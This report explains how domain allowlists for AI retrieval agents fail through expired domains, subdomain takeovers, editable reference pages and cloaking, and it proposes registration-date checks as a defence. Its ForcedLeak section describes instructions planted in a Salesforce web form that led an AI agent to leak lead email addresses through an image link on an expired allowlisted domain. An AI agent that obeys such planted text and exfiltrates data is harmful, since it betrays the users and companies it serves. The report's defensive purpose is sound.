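# How trusted-domain allowlists fail through expired domains and editable reference pages

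## What a list of trusted domains checks, and what it takes for granted

A *trusted-domain allowlist* is a list of domain names, such as who.int or nature.com, that an AI system may read from or send requests to. The software around the system blocks every other domain. Developers use these lists mostly with *retrieval agents*, which are AI systems that search for and read outside documents, then use them to answer questions or take actions. The lists are meant to keep unreliable pages out of the answers. But the software checks only the domain name, which doesn't guarantee what the page says. A domain can get a new owner, a page can change after someone has checked it, and anyone can edit most of Wikipedia.

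Suppose a developer builds an agent to answer health questions and lets it read only ten sites. Five come from the sample list in OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the US Food and Drug Administration, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other five are medical journals. The developer reviews the sites in October 2025 and finds nothing wrong. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism then said research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Edwards's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). On November 19 the CDC changed the page to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. Scientists told Scientific American that the suggestion of a link has no basis in evidence (*CDC Vaccine Website Promotes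 Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*).

In a hypothetical case, a parent asks the agent in December whether vaccines cause autism. The agent searches, opens the CDC page and, if it takes the page at face value, answers that the question is open. The citation is genuine, the address is on the list, and nobody has hacked anything. The change to the CDC page is real. A careful model might well notice that the World Health Organization disagrees, but the list would not have helped it do so, because all ten entries count the same.

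### From a question to a cited answer

A retrieval agent usually rewrites the user's question into shorter queries before sending them to a search engine. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who wants the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might start with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after looking at the first results, try a narrower query about one drug and a conference.

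For each result, the search tool typically returns the page's title, its address and some of its text (a *snippet*). A simple model answers from the top results, while a reasoning model can open a page, look for a phrase in it, and decide whether to search again. OpenAI's tool logs these steps as separate actions. In the mode OpenAI calls deep research, the model may go through hundreds of sources before writing. The model then gives an answer with citations, usually to fewer pages than it consulted.

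Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes much the same loop. In the worked example in its *Web search tool*, the model uses Wikipedia to answer a question about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The search result includes the page's address, title, encrypted text and date of last update, but has no field for who owned the domain on that date or who made the update.

A search snippet can also be older than the live page, because a search engine searches copies of pages stored during a *crawl*, in which a program follows links from page to page. An agent that reads the snippet and then opens the page may therefore see two different versions within a minute.

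An allowlist can filter the search results, so that the model never sees a snippet from an unlisted site, or block the fetch, so that the model cannot open an unlisted page. One list does not always do both. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* covers a set-up in which Claude's desktop app runs on another company's cloud. There, the search happens on that company's servers and the network allowlist governs only the fetching of pages, so keeping unlisted snippets out requires filtering the search as well.

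A softer method is to state the preference in the prompt. A sample prompt in OpenAI's guide to its deep research models favours official and primary websites over "SEO-heavy blogs", meaning blogs written to rank well in search engines. The model may not follow such an instruction, whereas a filter applies regardless, provided it works. In the forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, developers discuss blocked sites getting through OpenAI's tool in 13 of 213 cases. That filter used a list of forbidden domains. The failures in the rest of this report occur even when the filter works as intended.

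### The settings in current products

OpenAI's web search tool accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Developers enter each domain without the "https" prefix, and the entry also covers its *subdomains*, names formed by adding something in front, such as data.example.org for example.org. Microsoft offers the same filter, with the same limit, to customers who run OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, raised its limit to 100 domains per list in August 2026. Its announcement, *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), presents the feature as a way to narrow results to "trusted sources".

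Ordinary ChatGPT users got a similar feature on February 10, 2026, when they became able to focus deep research on specific websites "as trusted sources", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The user enters a list of sites and sets a switch. If the switch is off, ChatGPT reads only the listed sites. If it is on, ChatGPT gives those sites more weight but still searches the rest of the web, so the list is a preference rather than an allowlist. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, tells users to enter "a website or domain" and gives no rule for subdomains or single sections of a site.

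Anthropic's *Server tools* gives the most exact matching rules. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. For searches, an entry can also include a path, so example.com/blog allows only the blog posts. The tool that opens pages matches on the domain alone, and an entry that includes a path never matches any page. A developer who trusts one section of a large site can therefore limit searches to that section, but must allow the whole domain or subdomain before the agent can open a page there.

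Other companies allow much shorter lists. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, allows at most five domains, and in xAI's *Web Search* the list applies to both searching and browsing. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* accepts up to 20 domains to search within and up to 2,000 to exclude. Its users can also supply up to 20 page addresses for the model to read directly.

All these settings check the text of a web address. Amazon's also filters by a range of publication dates, which helps against stale articles. None of them checks who holds the domain, how long they have held it, or whether the page has changed since someone approved it.

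### What such lists keep out

Allowlists are still worth having. Without one, an agent may read almost anything its search engine returns, and getting a site into a search engine is easy. A website becomes eligible for ChatGPT's results once its owner allows OpenAI's crawler. OpenAI ranks results partly for reliability, but that only makes a bad page less likely to appear, while an allowlist blocks it unless its domain is listed. Someone who fills a newly registered domain with invented medical advice can't use it to reach an agent that reads only ten established sites.

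Chatbots pick up invented medical facts. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes "bixonimania", a made-up condition that researchers planted through fake preprints (papers posted before peer review). By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as real and fairly rare, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. A list confined to public health agencies would have kept those preprints out of a live search, but it could not have removed what a model had already learned from them in training.

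An allowlist can also help stop an agent from sending private data to an attacker. An attacker can hide instructions in a page that make an agent gather a user's private data, add it to a web address on the attacker's server, and request that address, which records the data in the server's log. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers a domain allowlist a much stronger defence against this than the other restrictions in Anthropic's fetching tool, provided that an attacker cannot collect the data through a listed domain.

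A list of trusted domains makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to get hold of a listed domain or get text onto one. How much harder depends on how much has changed since someone drew up the list.

### The assumptions behind a trusted name

Two moments matter here. Call *t0* the time when someone vetted the source and *t1* the time when the agent reads it. In the CDC example t0 is October 2025 and t1 is December. For many lists t0 is vaguer than that, because the person who wrote the list never opened most of the pages it covers and went by the reputation of the name. To get from "this domain was trustworthy at t0" to "this page is trustworthy at t1", one has to assume all of the following:

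1. The name still belongs to the owner whom someone vetted at t0.
2. That owner controls everything that appears under the name.
3. The text at t1 is text that the owner's editors would approve.
4. The agent receives the same content as the person who did the vetting.

These assumptions have to hold for every domain on the list, for the whole time between t0 and t1. Let *p* be the chance that something goes wrong with a given domain in a given year, *n* the number of domains and *T* the number of years between t0 and t1. If the domains fail independently, the chance that at least one has failed by t1 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, then after a year a list of ten domains has about a 10% chance of containing a bad entry, and a list of 100 has about a 63% chance. The risk varies a great deal between real domains (the CDC, for example, is very unlikely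 to lose its domain by failing to pay for renewal), but a long list that nobody rechecks is more likely to contain a bad entry than a short, recently checked one.

**Ownership.** Registering a domain is closer to taking out a renewable lease than to buying property. The holder pays a registrar for a term of one to ten years and can renew for as long as they like. If they stop paying, the name eventually becomes available to anyone, and some businesses specialise in *dropcatching*, which means registering an expired domain as soon as it is released for sale. The new holder also gets the domain's *residual trust*, meaning the links, reputation scores and list entries that still favour it. An allowlist entry has no expiry date, so it remains after the registration lapses. A sale can transfer the same trust without a lapse, for instance when a newspaper closes and someone buys its domain.

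A list of trusted domains takes for granted that a domain's holder controls what is published there. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the directory that converts a name into the numerical address of a server. A domain's holder writes the DNS entries for that domain and can create new subdomains without registering them. Each subdomain can lead to a different machine, often one run by an outside company. If the holder gives up the outside service but forgets to remove the entry, the result is a *dangling DNS record*, and a stranger may be able to claim the abandoned service and publish under the trusted name. Because allowlists include subdomains automatically, one line can cover hundreds of servers that nobody checked. *User-generated content*, text that ordinary visitors can add or change, breaks the same assumption even when every DNS entry is correct. Strangers write the posts on reddit.com,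 for example, although the company behind Reddit owns the domain. OpenAI's sample list includes Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia among its blocked sites.

**Editorial approval.** Wikipedia stores each saved version of an article as a *revision*. The article's ordinary address normally leads to the newest revision, which may be ten seconds old and read by no one but its author. Volunteers undo many bad edits, but an agent may read one before they do, and because many agents rely on the same few pages, one bad edit can end up in many answers. Even after the article is corrected, the edit can remain in a *snapshot*, a stored copy of a page or a whole site from one point in time. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes an edit just before a scheduled snapshot so that the snapshot includes it.

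The CDC example also fits here, though less clearly. The domain never changed owners, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science". TribLive reported that Debra Houry, a senior CDC official who had resigned that August, had spoken to several of the agency's scientists and found none who knew of the change. Whether the assumption failed depends on who counts as the editors. A developer who put the CDC on a list probably had its scientists in mind, but a domain filter can't specify who edits a site's pages.

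An allowlist assumes that the agent receives the same page a person would see when checking the address. But a web server can choose what to send for each request. In *cloaking*, the server recognises an AI agent's requests and sends it a page that no human visitor sees, so a person who checks the address will find nothing wrong even at t1. In *split-view poisoning*, the content changes between the first check and a later fetch, often because the domain has a new owner. OpenAI's tool has a setting that makes the agent search stored pages instead of the live web. This changes which version the agent reads, but the stored copy dates from the crawler's last visit, which may not match t0.

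## How an expired domain passes to a new owner, and how the change can be detected

*Generic domains* have endings such as .com, .org and .net. When the owner of one stops paying, it usually takes between five and eleven weeks to become available to a new owner, and for most of that time the original owner can still get it back. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names, sets the rules for this process. *Registrars* sell domains to the public, while a *registry* keeps the central database for all domains with a given ending. If a generic domain has lapsed and been registered again, anyone who looks it up in that database can often see this from its record.

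### From a missed payment to a new registration

Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, a registrar must remind the holder about a month before a domain expires, again about a week before, and once more within five days after expiry if the holder has not renewed. The reminders go only to the holder, who can easily miss them. The network security company Infoblox lists forgotten email accounts and departed employees among the reasons organisations lose domains. If the holder's contact address is at the expiring domain itself, mail to it may also stop arriving once the domain expires.

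The table follows a domain that expires on March 1, assuming that its registrar allows the longest usual grace period.

| Stage | Usual length | Example dates | Who can take the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal grace period | Up to 45 days | March 1 to April 15 | The old holder can renew, or the registrar may auction the domain |
| Redemption period | 30 days | April 15 to May 15 | Only the old holder, usually for a higher fee |
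| Pending deletion | 5 days | May 15 to May 20 | Nobody |
| Release | – | May 20 | Anyone |

The British registry Nominet gives these lengths in its *Domain Lifecycle* for the generic endings it manages. The grace period varies most, because ICANN lets registrars delete a domain at any time after it expires. If a registrar deletes it immediately, a stranger can register the domain after 35 days instead of 80.

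The expiry date in the public record is a poor warning that a registration may lapse. Nominet's system automatically extends each registration by a year on the day it expires, and the registrar can undo the extension during the grace period. The record may therefore show an expiry date a year ahead even though the holder has not paid.

A website can also keep working for weeks after its domain expires. The registrar must disconnect it for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew, and the registry must keep it disconnected during the redemption period. An agent that tries to open the site while it is disconnected gets an error or a notice that the registration has expired. A developer could check a listed site's registration after repeated errors, although websites go down for many other reasons.

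Dropcatching services use software to track domains that are close to deletion. *Echoes of the Past*, by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, cites earlier research in which some domains were re-registered less than a second after release. A customer places a *backorder*, a request to catch a particular domain. If several customers want the same domain, the service may auction it among them.

Several registrars auction expired domains before the registry deletes them, and the winner takes over the existing registration. The domain then normally keeps its original creation date, which makes this kind of sale much harder to detect.

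The security company Infoblox lost one of its own domains when it missed the renewal, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen to more than $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox that the buyers of their expired domains had asked for over $100,000.

ICANN's rules do not bind *country-code domains*, such as those ending in .uk or .de, whose registries set their own periods. In Belgium, a deleted domain spends 40 days in quarantine before release, according to DNS Belgium's *Delete, quarantine and reactivate*. In Germany, the old holder has a 30-day redemption period to recover the domain, after which the first applicant gets it. German holders recovered only about 0.9% of deleted domains in the early 2010s, according to *Without The 30-Day Redemption Grace Period (RGP) Quite A Few .de Domains* from DENIC, the German registry.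 Most of the other holders had presumably given up their domains on purpose. Some countries have no redemption period.

### What the buyer gets, and who finds out

The buyer of an expired domain gets the name and any trust still attached to it, while the old website's files stay with the old owner or its hosting company. Search engines may still rank the domain well because other sites link to it, and security products that score domains partly by age may rate it more favourably than a new one. The buyer may also receive email meant for the old owner.

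The buyer can also get a valid certificate, the file that lets a browser show a secure connection. An ordinary certificate confirms only that whoever runs the site controls the domain, and the buyer does. An agent that checks for a secure connection will therefore find nothing wrong.

Requests to an abandoned domain can continue for years. Infoblox describes an expired domain that media websites had used to load page content. The sites kept requesting files from it, and the requests went unanswered until February 2026, when an attacker registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) covers several groups that look for abandoned domains that still receive such requests. An agent with an expired domain on its allowlist is another source of these requests, and unlike a browser, it may repeat what it receives as fact.

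When a domain changes owner, nobody has to tell the people who rely on it. ICANN's reminders go to the old holder, not to the person who wrote the allowlist, and Muzammil and colleagues note that there is no standard way to alert users. The person who wrote the allowlist could look up the owner, but for most generic domains the public record now hides the owner's name for privacy reasons.

### How many domains change hands

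When a domain appears with a new creation date, Infoblox researchers check whether the name is already in their history of every domain the company has seen. In the first half of 2026, they counted an average of 50,400 re-registered generic domains a day, nearly 20% of all new generic registrations. Among .com domains, the share was 24.5%. The total rises to about 65,000 a day with the re-registered country-code domains that Infoblox could detect.

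Muzammil and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Infoblox built a system called EchoLoc to find out how many re-registered domains still have visitors and how many of those are dangerous. It found 1.5 million re-registrations over 32 days in July and August 2025, or about 46,600 a day. Infoblox's customers, mostly large companies, looked up about 66,000 of those domains after they had changed hands. The researchers judged 9,171 of these to be malicious.

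Infoblox's threat data already covered about 43,000 of the 66,000 domains and identified some 5,300 of the malicious ones. For the other 23,000, EchoLoc tried to download each site's page and take a screenshot. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated how threatening the page looked and gave a confidence score for that rating. A separate classifier combined these scores with features of the page and flagged 3,841 domains.

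On test pages that a security professional had labelled by hand, 95% of the pages the classifier flagged were malicious (its precision), and it caught 95% of the malicious pages (its recall). Precision may have been somewhat lower on the 23,000 new domains. The classifier flagged only about 17% of them, whereas 26% of the labelled pages were malicious, and false alarms make up a larger share of flagged pages when malicious pages are rarer.

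Infoblox counted 46,600 re-registrations a day in summer 2025, and EchoLoc counted about 65,000 a day in early 2026. The increase could come from growth, better coverage or both. These daily numbers are easier to compare than the shares of new registrations, which were nearly 20% in Infoblox's count and only about 1% in EchoLoc's. The totals behind those shares must count different things, since EchoLoc's was 144.6 million registrations in 32 days, or about 4.5 million a day, while Infoblox's figures imply only about 250,000 new generic registrations a day. Both counts rest on data from the same company, so they are not independent evidence.

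Most buyers are not attackers. Investors buy old domains to resell them or earn money from their visitors, and security companies, including Infoblox, buy some to keep them away from criminals. In the EchoLoc study, 86% of the re-registered domains that customers looked up were benign. But even a harmless buyer makes an allowlist entry wrong, because a developer who listed a medical charity did not mean to approve whatever a domain investor later puts at that domain.

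EchoLoc's count of malicious sites is also a poor measure of the danger to AI agents. Of the 3,841 newly flagged sites, 3,039 were about gambling, and most of the rest were adult sites or scams. An agent looking for advice on a drug is unlikely to take it from a gambling site. A copy of the charity's old website with one dose changed would be far more dangerous, and EchoLoc might well have classed it as benign, because its classifier relies on signs such as gambling keywords, disguised code and too many forms. The study therefore shows that people buy old domains for their visitors and often abuse them, but not how often anyone uses one to spread convincing false information.

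Neither study gives a rate for the kind of domain that people put on allowlists. More than half of the domains in EchoLoc's count had first appeared in 2023 or later, while a list of trusted sources would mostly contain older ones. As an illustration, if each of the 50 domains on a list independently had a 0.5% chance of changing hands in a given year, the formula from the previous section would give about a 22% chance of at least one change in a year and about 53% over three years.

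Renewal statistics suggest that 0.5% is not an absurdly high guess. CircleID's *CENTR Study Highlights Role of Content in Domain Renewal* reports that in a 2024 study by an association of European registries, holders renewed 90.3% of country-code domains with active websites, so nearly one in ten lapsed. Large institutions almost certainly renew more reliably, and many lapsed domains never find a buyer, but a small charity or a local newspaper may be closer to the average.

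### Taking over part of a domain that never expired

A large public agency is unlikely to forget to renew its main domain, but it may well forget about a subdomain. Suppose a team at an agency builds a test website on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which gives the site an address under one of Microsoft's domains. The team then adds a *CNAME record*, a DNS entry that makes one name an alias for another, so that visitors to test.agency.example reach the Azure site. Two years later the team deletes the site but leaves the record, which is now a dangling DNS record. If Azure lets another customer create a site at the old Azure address, visitors to test.agency.example will reach that customer's site. An attacker could do this without the agency's main domain expiring and without breaking into any of its computers.

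In February 2025 this happened to the CDC. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that search results for cdc.gov included dozens of links to pornographic videos, and alerted Infoblox. Infoblox researchers Portal and Burton traced the links to a subdomain that pointed to an abandoned Azure site. They named the attacker Hazy Hawk, though it may be several groups sharing one service, and found that it had been taking over subdomains since at least December 2023. Its other victims included the state of Alabama, Australia's health department, the University of California, Berkeley, and University College London.

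The pages on the CDC subdomain ranked well in search results because of the CDC's reputation. A health agent with cdc.gov on its allowlist could have opened them, because an entry for a domain normally covers its subdomains. The agent would probably have ignored the content, since Hazy Hawk wanted to send people to scams and had no interest in changing medical advice. But Hazy Hawk also put up an imitation company website about thermostats and smart home devices on a hijacked subdomain of Honeywell, which makes thermostats. Portal and Burton think such pages are meant to fool automated visitors. An attacker could write a similarly plausible page about vaccines.

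These takeovers were common well before 2025. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) monitored names that pointed to cloud services for three years, during which their list grew from 1.5 million names to 3.1 million. They downloaded the pages regularly and looked for sudden changes of language, site indexes listing several thousand pages, or the same unrelated content on many organisations' sites at once. They found 20,904 hijacks, which affected 31% of the Fortune 500. Many lasted no more than 15 days, but over a third lasted longer than 65 days.

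About 75% of the abuse was an attempt to manipulate search rankings, which matters for retrieval agents because they usually start with a search engine. Every hijack in the study involved a service that let customers choose the name of their site, as Azure did, so an attacker could request the abandoned name. Where a cloud provider assigned addresses at random, attackers would have had to try repeatedly to get the right one. Frieß and colleagues found no case in which anyone had succeeded, and therefore recommend random names. Portal and Burton note that Azure and some other providers have since added protections, though Hazy Hawk still found sites it could take.

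In June 2026 the security company Cyble described a campaign that took over larger parts of organisations' domains. An organisation can hand all the names under a subdomain to a cloud provider's DNS service, so that its staff can create new names there. If the organisation closes its account with the provider but leaves the record pointing to that service in its own DNS, another customer may be able to take control of every name under the subdomain. Cyble's *Borrowed Trust* (2026) identifies 163 victims in more than 30 countries, including government agencies, health systems and universities. In over 150 cases the attacker exploited abandoned Azure DNS services.

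The attacker used the subdomains, which had valid certificates, to show Thai-language gambling pages to visitors from Thailand. A pharmaceutical company's subdomain had last received a legitimate certificate in October 2019, and the attacker obtained a certificate for it in April 2026. When Cyble published its findings, 161 of the 163 organisations had not regained control of their subdomains. The same month, *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) reported hijacked subdomains at Columbia University and Washington University in St. Louis, and again at Berkeley.

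The owner of a domain can prevent all this by removing a service's DNS record whenever it closes the service. An outsider who maintains an allowlist cannot remove those records, and usually doesn't know which subdomains exist.

### Comparing the registration date

The list's maintainer can do more about expired domains. When a generic domain lapses and someone registers it again, the registry gives it a new creation date. ICANN requires registries of generic domains to publish this date, so software can check it automatically:

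1. At t0, when a developer vets the source, the software looks up the domain in the registry's records and stores its creation date.
2. Before the agent uses the domain, the software looks it up again.
3. If the creation date is now later than the stored date, the software suspends the entry, and the agent cannot use that domain until a person has reviewed it again.
4. The software also suspends the entry if the record shows that the domain is in its redemption period or awaiting deletion.

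Suppose a developer vets a charity's website in October 2025 and stores the domain's creation date, which is in 2004. The charity closes, its registration expires on March 1, 2026, and a buyer registers the domain on May 20. An agent with an ordinary allowlist would read the buyer's pages that evening. Software that checks the registration record would have found the domain in its redemption period by mid-April and suspended the allowlist entry, five weeks before the buyer registered the domain. If the software had not run since February, it would find the new creation date after the purchase in May and suspend the entry then.

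The third step works even if the developer didn't store the creation date, as long as they know when they vetted the site (t0). The domain must have existed at t0, so a creation date after t0 means someone has registered it again since.

A daily lookup is usually enough, because redemption and pending deletion together last 35 days. For 50 domains, that is about 1,500 lookups a month. The standard tool is the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which returns machine-readable registration records. APNIC's *The current state of RDAP* (2026) puts total use at about 100 billion queries a month, mostly from automated systems, so the extra load would be tiny.

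EchoLoc finds re-registrations in much the same way, by comparing old and new registration records for millions of domains. A developer's task is simpler because the software only has to track the domains on one allowlist. None of the allowlist settings in the previous section includes this check, so the developer would have to add it.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library where programmers publish and install Python software, has run a similar check since 2025. An attacker could buy the expired domain behind a user's email address, set up a mail server, ask PyPI to reset the user's password, and publish malicious code under the user's name. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that this happened to at least one project in 2022. Most active accounts now also need a second proof of identity at login, but some older ones do not.

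PyPI first checked the domains of all its users' email addresses in April 2025 and now checks their status every day. If a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and will not send password resets to them. By August 2025, it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses. PyPI does not say how many attacks this prevented, and many of the domains may never have attracted an attacker. But PyPI's experience shows that a public service can check a large collection of domains daily and act on the results without waiting for a complaint.

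PyPI acts on a domain's status, which gives an earlier warning than its creation date. An allowlist needs both, because the creation date still reveals a change that happened while the software was not running. Suspending a source may also leave an agent without its only source on a subject until someone has time to review it. PyPI largely avoids this problem because its users can add a second email address.

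### Where the date check fails

The check does not detect sales that keep the original registration, including private sales and the registrar auctions held before deletion. Infoblox leaves these sales out of its count for the same reason, so its figure of 65,000 a day understates total changes of ownership. PyPI ignores them on purpose because it assumes that the buyer and seller of an unexpired domain are acting together legitimately. That assumption is reasonable for an email account but much less so for an allowlist. If a newspaper closes and sells its domain to a marketing company, the sale may be legal, but the developer's reasons for trusting the site no longer apply.

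How much this matters depends on how domains on allowlists usually change hands, and there are no good figures on that. If half of all changes in the illustrative list of 50 domains were sales that keep the creation date, the date check would reduce the yearly chance of an undetected change from about 22% to about 12%.

Software could look for other signs of a sale, such as a new registrar or new *name servers*, the machines that answer DNS queries for a domain. Infoblox warns that these are weak evidence, because owners also switch providers for ordinary reasons and investors sometimes set up a domain to resemble a normal website. It would make sense to have a person check the site after such a change, rather than suspend it automatically.

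The owner's name would settle many of these cases, but most records for generic domains don't show it. Without the name, the software also raises some false alarms, because it cannot distinguish a new owner from an old one who let the domain lapse and then registered it again. Muzammil and colleagues think such re-registrations are uncommon, since an owner has many chances to renew first. When one does happen, a developer can contact the organisation and restore the entry with the new date.

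A change of owner is harder to detect for country-code domains, because ICANN does not require their registries to publish creation dates or run RDAP. APNIC estimates that about 60% of them run it. auDA, which runs Australia's registry, used to publish creation and expiry dates, but some companies used them to send unsolicited renewal notices, according to its *WHOIS Policy* (2026). It now hides both dates, and outsiders can request a creation date from auDA only in limited circumstances, such as a formal dispute over the domain. A developer whose list includes Australian sites therefore has to review them by hand or accept the risk of missing a change of owner.

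Since December 6, 2025, DENIC has published the date when each .de domain's current registration began, which public lookups did not previously show. It now also publishes the names of holders that are companies, associations or other organisations, but not those of private individuals. DENIC's *Update on the WHOIS query* attributes the change to Germany's version of the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. The heise online article *NIS2 implementation* reports that the lookup can return its results in a format that software can read. For a German hospital or newspaper, software could therefore compare the holder's name as well as the date, and detect a sale that would go unnoticed with a .com domain.

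A domain may also have changed hands before t0. A developer who lists a site because of its long-standing reputation may be approving someone who bought the domain last year, and the software would then store the creation date of the buyer's registration as the correct one. If a charity has been online since 2005 but the record gives a creation date in 2025, the developer should find out why before adding the site. The reason may be harmless, such as the charity's move to a new web address.

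The date check can't detect hijacks through dangling DNS records. The registration of cdc.gov did not change when Hazy Hawk took over its subdomain, so every hijacked page would have passed. A narrower allowlist entry helps more. Under Anthropic's matching rules, an entry for www.cdc.gov would cover the main website and exclude a forgotten test site elsewhere under cdc.gov, but the developer would have to add any other CDC subdomains the agent needs one by one. Narrow entries don't prevent every hijack, because about 9% of the hijacked names that Frieß and colleagues found were main domains whose owners had pointed them at a cloud service and then abandoned the service.

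Developers can also watch the public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. Cyble recommends that organisations check these logs for unexpected certificates on their own subdomains, especially after a long gap. The maintainer of an allowlist could do the same for the sites on it. Legitimate sites renew their certificates all the time, so a new one does not prove a takeover, but a certificate for a subdomain that has had none issued for six years is a good reason to suspend that subdomain from the allowlist and ask its owner about the change.

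## Trusted sites that changed hands

In July 2025, Noma Security reported finding an expired domain on an allowlist protecting a Salesforce AI agent. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and it stayed on the list as a Salesforce domain. The other domains in this section, which had belonged to scholarly journals, news sites and a marketing company, also kept some of their old standing after strangers took them over. But most of the new owners wanted fees or advertising money and probably never thought about AI agents.

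### The expired domain on Salesforce's list

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and *leads*, people who might become customers. With Salesforce's product Agentforce, employees can ask an AI agent about those records. The allowlist was part of a *Content Security Policy*, a set of rules for which domains a web browser may load images and other material from. It therefore limited where data could be sent but not what the agent could read.

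*ForcedLeak*, by Willison, summarises Noma's attack, which began with a Salesforce feature that puts a contact form on a company's public website. Anyone can fill in the form, and Noma's researchers typed instructions for the agent into it. When an employee later asked the agent about the resulting lead, it answered the question and also followed the researchers' instructions. It looked up other leads' email addresses and added an image to its reply, with those email addresses in the image's URL. The employee's browser requested the image without the employee clicking on anything, and that request delivered the data to the server.

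The browser would not have loaded an image from an unlisted domain. But one of the listed domains, connected to Salesforce, had expired, and the researchers re-registered it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. It is unclear how long the domain had been available. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

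Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. The main fix came on September 8, six weeks after the report, and the flaw became public on September 25. These dates are from ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

Salesforce took back the expired domain and began checking the web addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones. It told The Hacker News (2025) that this would stop agents from producing or calling malicious links after someone had slipped them instructions. The new allowlist is stricter than the one that failed and covers more of what the agent does, but it still depends on Salesforce noticing when a listed domain lapses. Checking the registration record daily, as the previous section describes, would probably have revealed this lapse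 before anyone could buy the domain.

An expired domain is more dangerous on a list that controls where an agent can send data than on one that controls what it can read. An attacker stealing data chooses the destination, so one expired entry among hundreds is enough. An attacker planting false information has to wait for the agent to find the page and choose to open it, and the agent may then compare the page with others. ForcedLeak shows that a large software company can leave an expired domain on a security list, but not how an agent would treat false text on such a domain.

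### Journals with impostors at their old addresses

A *hijacked journal* is a fake that uses a real journal's title and serial number to collect publication fees from authors. It typically accepts papers on almost any subject within days and without peer review. Anna Abalkina, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, co-founded the main public list of these fakes, the Hijacked Journal Checker, which is run with the news site Retraction Watch. The list had more than 300 entries in November 2024 and more than 350 in May 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that it had 400 by that December.

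The Checker's total includes both journals that lost their domains and journals that kept them. Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two hijacking methods. Some impostors build a website at a new address and claim it is the journal's real one. In 2024, for example, a fraudulent publisher copied 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other publishers so closely that only the web addresses differed. An allowlist works well against this method because the impostor's address isn't on it. Other impostors register the journal's expired domain, and an allowlist lets them through.

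Impostors value an old domain because scholarly databases link to it. Authors may check whether a journal is genuine by looking it up in Scopus, a database owned by Elsevier, or in the Master Journal List from Clarivate, which owns the rival database Web of Science. If the database links to the impostor's site, the fake journal will appear genuine. Universities and governments also use Scopus to draw up lists of journals in which they encourage or even pay researchers to publish. People therefore rely on these databases much as an agent relies on an allowlist.

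The table shows what happened to four journals. The details come from Abalkina's *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (2023) and, for *Linguistica Antverpiensia*, Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*.

| Journal | How the domain became available | What the new holder did | Database affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Russian Law Journal* | The journal stopped publishing in 2021 and its domain expired at the end of 2022 | Set up an imitation by January 2023 | Clarivate's list still linked to it in May 2023 |
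| *Journal of Academic Leadership* | The domain expired and was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021 | Bought it by March 2022 and used it for a fake journal | Scopus linked to it, then removed the link |
| *Lampyrid* | The domain expired | Built a site imitating the journal, which a researcher noticed in May 2023 | Clarivate's list linked to it |
| *Linguistica Antverpiensia* | The journal lengthened its title and moved to a new domain | Registered the old domain in 2021 and used the old title | Scopus indexed the impostor's papers, even after the discovery |

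The takeover of the *Russian Law Journal*'s domain had the most visible after-effects. Web of Science indexed 59 papers under the journal's name for 2022 and 2023, when the real journal no longer existed, so all of them may have come from the impostor. The imitation was still running at the original address in 2025. *Linguistica Antverpiensia* was still publishing when it lost its old domain. A developer who had allowlisted that domain would have needed to notice the move and delete the entry, but would have had little reason to look while the new site worked.

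*Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (Abalkina, 2024) found 67 hijacked journals that had entered the database since 2013. In 34 cases, Scopus's link to the journal's homepage led to the impostor's site, and in 44, Scopus listed the impostor's papers under the real journal's name (11 journals are in both groups). In September 2023, 41 of the 67 were still distorting Scopus's records.

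Readers can sometimes spot a hijacked journal from its papers. A Russian scholar exposed one after finding an article about the Soviet resistance to Germany's 1941 invasion in a supposed cell biology journal. An agent might notice such a mismatch if it looked at the whole journal, but it usually opens a single paper that matches its query, and a cell biology paper would look normal there.

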